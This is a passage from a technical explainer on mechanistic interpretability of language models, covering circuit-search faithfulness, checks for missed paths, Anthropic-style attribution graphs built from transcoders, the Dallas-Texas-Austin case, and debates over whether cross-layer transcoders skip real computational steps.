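Chen, Jin and colleagues go further and argue that their different sheaves are all active during normal operation. Their results don't seem to establish this. When they removed the first sheaf and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. The second sheaf could do the task in isolation, but it did not take over, even though 93% of its connections were still in place. Either the few connections it shared with the first sheaf were essential, or the other remaining connections interfered.

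Their theoretical explanation also leaves room for doubt. A large network contains so many subsets of connections that some very different ones will add up to nearly the same output. If the right answer leads by a large margin, small differences between these sums don't change which answer the model gives. A search can then find many faithful circuits because there are so many combinations, whether or not the model has many separate mechanisms.

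A stricter definition of faithfulness reduces the problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues used Edge Pruning, another search method, to compare circuits trained only to choose the right name with circuits trained to match the model's probabilities for every token. The two least similar circuits overlapped by 6% when trained only to choose the name and by 34% when trained to match the probabilities. Matching the full output therefore rules out many alternatives, but different runs can still produce circuits that mostly differ.

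The results also depend on the prompts and the type of intervention. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In one experiment, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

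### Checking for missed paths

The easiest check is to run the search twice on a small model with different thresholds and compare the individual paths it finds, rather than benchmark scores. If the pruning bound holds, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 can only add paths with effects between those two values. Any new path with an effect above 0.5 is a counterexample, because the first search should have found it. In the cancellation example, the second search would keep B and then find the completion with an effect of +5.

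An exhaustive search up to a fixed length can find a path whose partial path has an effect of exactly zero, which lowering the threshold can't do. GPT-2 small has about 515,000 paths through three or fewer components and 16 million through four or fewer, counting heads separately and ignoring token positions. With IPE's calculation, searching the first set is quite manageable and searching the second may be feasible. The results would also show directly how effects change with length, at least for short paths. But redundant paths would still score zero if the search removed them one at a time, so it should also measure what each path contributes when restored to an altered run.

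For longer paths, a researcher can sample random completions of the dropped partial paths, as suggested earlier for Qwen. If none of 3,000 completions exceeds the threshold, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand do. But for a head with five trillion routes leading to it, one in a thousand is still five billion paths. If only a few paths were important, a uniform sample would almost certainly miss them. A better sample would favour connections with large gradients or large effects of either sign, and include some random choices for components where the gradient is misleading.

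Finally, before dropping a partial path, a search can extend it by each earlier component in turn and add up the positive and negative effects separately. It would then drop the path only if both totals were small. In the cancellation example, the totals are +5 and −4.9, instead of a single score of 0.1. In GPT-2 small, this check takes at most 156 extra measurements for each path the search is about to drop. It would also help a search that keeps only positive scores, which would otherwise discard a completion that scores +3 because another scores −5 and makes the total negative. The check can still miss effects that cancel further back, since each extension's own score may combine many paths.

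## Attribution graphs that sum over paths of every length

The searches described so far have to drop paths because there are too many to follow one by one. If every step between two parts of a network is linear, a single matrix calculation can add up paths of all lengths without listing them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *Circuit Tracing* to build attribution graphs, which show how a language model produced one token on one prompt. They developed the method at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model at the time.

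### Making the model linear for one prompt

The MLPs are the main obstacle, so Ameisen and colleagues replace them with transcoders, as Turner and colleagues did in their one-layer model. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) contrasts transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which also find features. An autoencoder reconstructs a set of activations, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP in the computation. Each feature takes a weighted sum of the residual stream. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the feature becomes active and writes to the stream in proportion to the sum. Training penalises activity, so few features are active at once. In the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 of the 10 million features were active per token.

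Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature in an ordinary, per-layer transcoder helps reconstruct the output of only one MLP.

The model with its MLPs swapped out is called the replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct at each layer and position. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The resulting model produces exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt, though it may reach them differently.

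With the attention patterns and normalization scaling fixed, one feature's output reaches the next feature's input only through multiplication by fixed matrices. A feature with activation 2 and a connection of weight 1.5 adds 3 to the next feature's input. That feature's total input is the sum of such contributions. The thresholds are still nonlinear, but they apply after the sum and don't affect how much each feature contributes to it.

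Each contribution is an edge in the graph, covering all the routes between two features that don't pass through other features, including routes through several attention heads. Path length counts edges, so a path of length one can pass through more than one component. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs don't show why a head attends where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out to add this information in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

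### Adding up the paths

Let A be the matrix of direct influences, with a row for each target and a column for each source. To get an entry of A², we multiply the influence of the source on some middle node by the influence of that node on the target, then add up the products for every possible middle node. A² therefore contains the total over all paths of two edges, A³ the total over all paths of three, and so on. The total influence is

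B = A + A² + A³ + ⋯

We don't have to compute the powers separately. In the product (I − A)(I + A + A² + ⋯), where I is the identity matrix, everything except I cancels. The second bracket is therefore the inverse of I − A, which gives

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The sum always exists, because signals only move forward through the network and so no path can go on forever.

A graph might have three nodes: an embedding, a feature and a logit. The feature gets all its input from the embedding. The logit receives +6 from the feature and −4 directly from the embedding, so the embedding's net contribution to the logit is +2.

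Ameisen and colleagues don't put these signed numbers into A. They take absolute values and then divide each node's inputs by their total, so that they sum to 1. (They mention setting negative values to zero as an alternative, but their published procedure uses absolute values.) In the example, A becomes:

| Target | From embedding | From feature | From logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
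| Feature | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The only nonzero entry in A² is the influence of the embedding on the logit through the feature, 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A³ is zero, so the total influence of the embedding on the logit is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.

The method takes absolute values, so opposing paths both count and it avoids the losses from cancellation that affect a search with a threshold. But the total of 1 doesn't show whether the embedding raised or lowered the logit, or that its two routes mostly cancelled.

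The normalisation also builds in some of the decay that the other studies try to measure. No entry of A is larger than 1, so adding an edge cannot make a path stronger. The pruning bound therefore holds for single paths in these graphs, whatever the underlying model.

The total for each length is less constrained, so the distribution over lengths can be informative. A random walk backwards from the logit, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share, ends at an embedding or an error term, since neither has inputs. The entry of Aᵏ for an embedding and the logit is the probability that the walk reaches that embedding after exactly k steps. If every feature drew only on features in the layer just below, all walks would be long, and long paths would carry all the influence.

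Error terms still bias these graphs towards short paths, because a long path has more chances to end at one. If a fifth of the input at every step came from error terms, 64% of two-edge paths would reach an embedding, but only 21% of seven-edge paths would. Some long paths would then be missing only because the transcoder is imperfect.

### What remains after pruning

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by total influence on the logits and keep enough of the highest-ranked ones to account for 80% of it. They then rank the remaining edges in a similar way and keep enough to account for 98% of their influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

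Two scores measure how much a graph explains. Completeness is the share of the inputs to influential nodes that doesn't come from error terms. The replacement score is stricter because it is the share of the influence on the logits that traces all the way back to embeddings. Nodes removed by pruning count as errors. The table shows the results for one prompt that asked for an acronym.

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
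|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, error terms and discarded nodes supplied 30% of the input to the nodes that mattered. On some prompts, the graph explains almost nothing. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

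Ranking nodes can preserve weak paths that would be lost if paths were dropped one at a time. A node's influence is the sum over all its routes to the logits, so a node with fifty routes can be kept even if each route is negligible. This works less well for long prompts, where Ameisen and colleagues may build the graph greedily, starting from the logits and expanding the most influential nodes first. They treat unexpanded nodes as errors. A feature that acts through many weak nodes may then be assigned no influence, because the procedure never expands any of them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a similar limit, tracing inputs for only the 7,500 most influential features before applying the same 80% and 98% cutoffs.

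The graphs also omit inactive features. In Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for familiar names switch it off. This is part of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but a graph for that question wouldn't include the "can't answer" features unless somebody added them by hand.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the influence scores by ablating every feature on 20 prompts. A feature's total influence on the logits predicted the change in the original model's output better than its direct edges did. This is some evidence that paths of several edges matter in the original model and not only in the graph. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of ablation was 0.72.

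When the replacement model and the original were perturbed in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences compounded over further layers. Attribution graphs are therefore least reliable for effects that pass through many layers, so they are weak evidence for claims about long paths in particular.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the model first works out that the state is Texas, and also that it uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

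The researchers grouped features with similar roles by hand. On the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate features that raise the logit for "Austin". The word "capital" contributes through a separate group of features that promotes the names of capitals in general. The direct route goes from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas", so it is one edge shorter.

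The graph describes only the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model continue with words that weren't capitals.

To test the intermediate step, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said "Dallas", so the direct route was available, but the state features determined the answer. This experiment shows that Haiku can use the intermediate entity it represents, which the decoding results for Llama 3 on chains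 of facts couldn't show for that model.

The suppression experiment doesn't show how much each route normally contributes. Lindsey and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, and a change that large might overwhelm a direct route that usually accounts for much of Austin's lead. Setting the "Texas" features to zero and measuring how much of that lead remained would give a better comparison.

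Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found a similar mixture of routes in Google's Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model than Haiku. Their replications, published on Neuronpedia, show both "Texas" features and direct paths from Dallas to Austin. But these are selected examples. The Haiku researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How cross-layer features shorten paths

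For the capital-city analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Both had 10 million features and described the same 18-layer model. The per-layer graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph merged into features in layer 1.

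The growing residual stream may explain such chains, because a model has to strengthen an early signal repeatedly to stop it from fading. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature each time, while a single cross-layer feature can write the signal at every layer. If the seven features only repeat the same information, counting them as seven steps of reasoning would be misleading.

Ameisen and colleagues also plotted influence by path length for each type of transcoder, averaged over samples of ordinary text. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring the total influence of paths of each length in a language model. But the plot reflects the choice of features as well as the model, because changing the transcoder can shorten the average path by more than one edge in the same model.

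Shorter paths also improve the replacement score, because they pass fewer error terms. On a prompt from a patent document, completeness was 0.80 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 for per-layer ones, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. If completeness is roughly the share that remains after each edge, a two-edge cross-layer path keeps 0.80² = 0.64 and a four-edge per-layer path keeps 0.78⁴ = 0.37. Path length could therefore explain most of the difference in score.

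A single feature can't replace every intermediate step. For example, suppose a feature should respond whenever two digits add up to 5. Its input is the sum of one term for each digit, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it responds to both of the first pair, it must also respond to at least one of the second pair, though neither adds up to 5. The graph therefore needs earlier features for particular combinations of digits. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has features for a last digit of 6 combined with a last digit of 9, which then activate features for sums ending in 5.

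### Whether the shortcuts hide real steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that cross-layer transcoders also remove steps that the model takes. A longer version on LessWrong demonstrates this on a small network with known weights. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first MLP computes the two XORs, and its second computes the AND.

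The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both MLPs perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table, and four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true. These features wrote the final answer directly, so the graph showed one step where the network takes two. A per-layer transcoder was just as accurate and kept both steps.

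Training encourages this because the penalty on a feature's activity depends on the length of all its output vectors joined together. Four output vectors of length 1, one for each of four layers, have a joint length of √4 = 2, while four separate features would incur a total penalty of about 4. The penalty is therefore smaller when an early feature writes the results of later steps than when separate features represent those steps.

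The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had no such imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

The two types also led to different explanations of how Gemma completes a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph included late features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and in an invented licence, it shifted the prediction towards similar forms, such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features and suggested that the model had memorised the text.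 According to the post, nobody knows the true mechanism, so the per-layer graph could be the wrong one.

Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the basic problem. In their Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph does not. They accept this trade-off because cross-layer graphs are easier to read and because a long chain breaks if the transcoder misses any one link. Per-layer transcoders also had no clear advantage in their perturbation tests. The two types were about equally faithful in direction, but errors built up slightly faster over several layers in the largest per-layer models.

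The Neuronpedia group found that cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores on GPT-2, even with similar numbers of parameters. This is a weaker defence, because shorter paths raise the score whether or not they match the model's actual computation.

Commenters on the LessWrong post questioned how much the toy example matters. One argued that a missing step is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than +1 and −1. This seems a good test, because a lookup table built from 16 inputs need not match the network on inputs between them. Another commenter had tried one of the proposed remedies, penalising the output vectors for each layer separately, on a transcoder for Qwen 3, and found that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

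### Path length as a sign of correct answers

Some researchers now use path lengths in attribution graphs to predict whether a model's answer is right. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how models answer questions using retrieved documents. For each of three datasets, they compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers by Llama 3 8B. The longest path in the graph tended to be longer for correct answers, and Qwen 3 8B gave similar results. The researchers interpret the longer paths as deeper processing of the evidence.

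However, the length of the longest path doesn't depend on how much influence that path carries. The graphs for correct answers also had more connections per node, and adding connections can lengthen a graph's longest path but never shorten it. The difference could therefore come from the extra connections, even if the answers don't depend on long paths.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the shortest path from any input token to the output instead. Its hypothesis is that a long or missing path means the model is ignoring its instructions or context. The two ideas are compatible, since a graph can have both a short path from the prompt and a long one, but neither measure shows how much paths of each length influence the output.

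Influence scores have also been useful outside language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to image generators. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, intervening on features linked by the graph corrected a colour bias more often than intervening on features that were merely active together. It also destroyed the pictured object less often, though still in a third of cases.

Better transcoders should make long paths easier to measure. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. If error terms supplied only 5% of the input at each edge, about 70% of seven-edge walks would reach an embedding, compared with 21% if they supplied 20%. Per-layer transcoders with errors that small would be more informative than cross-layer ones, because they would be less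 likely to skip intermediate steps.
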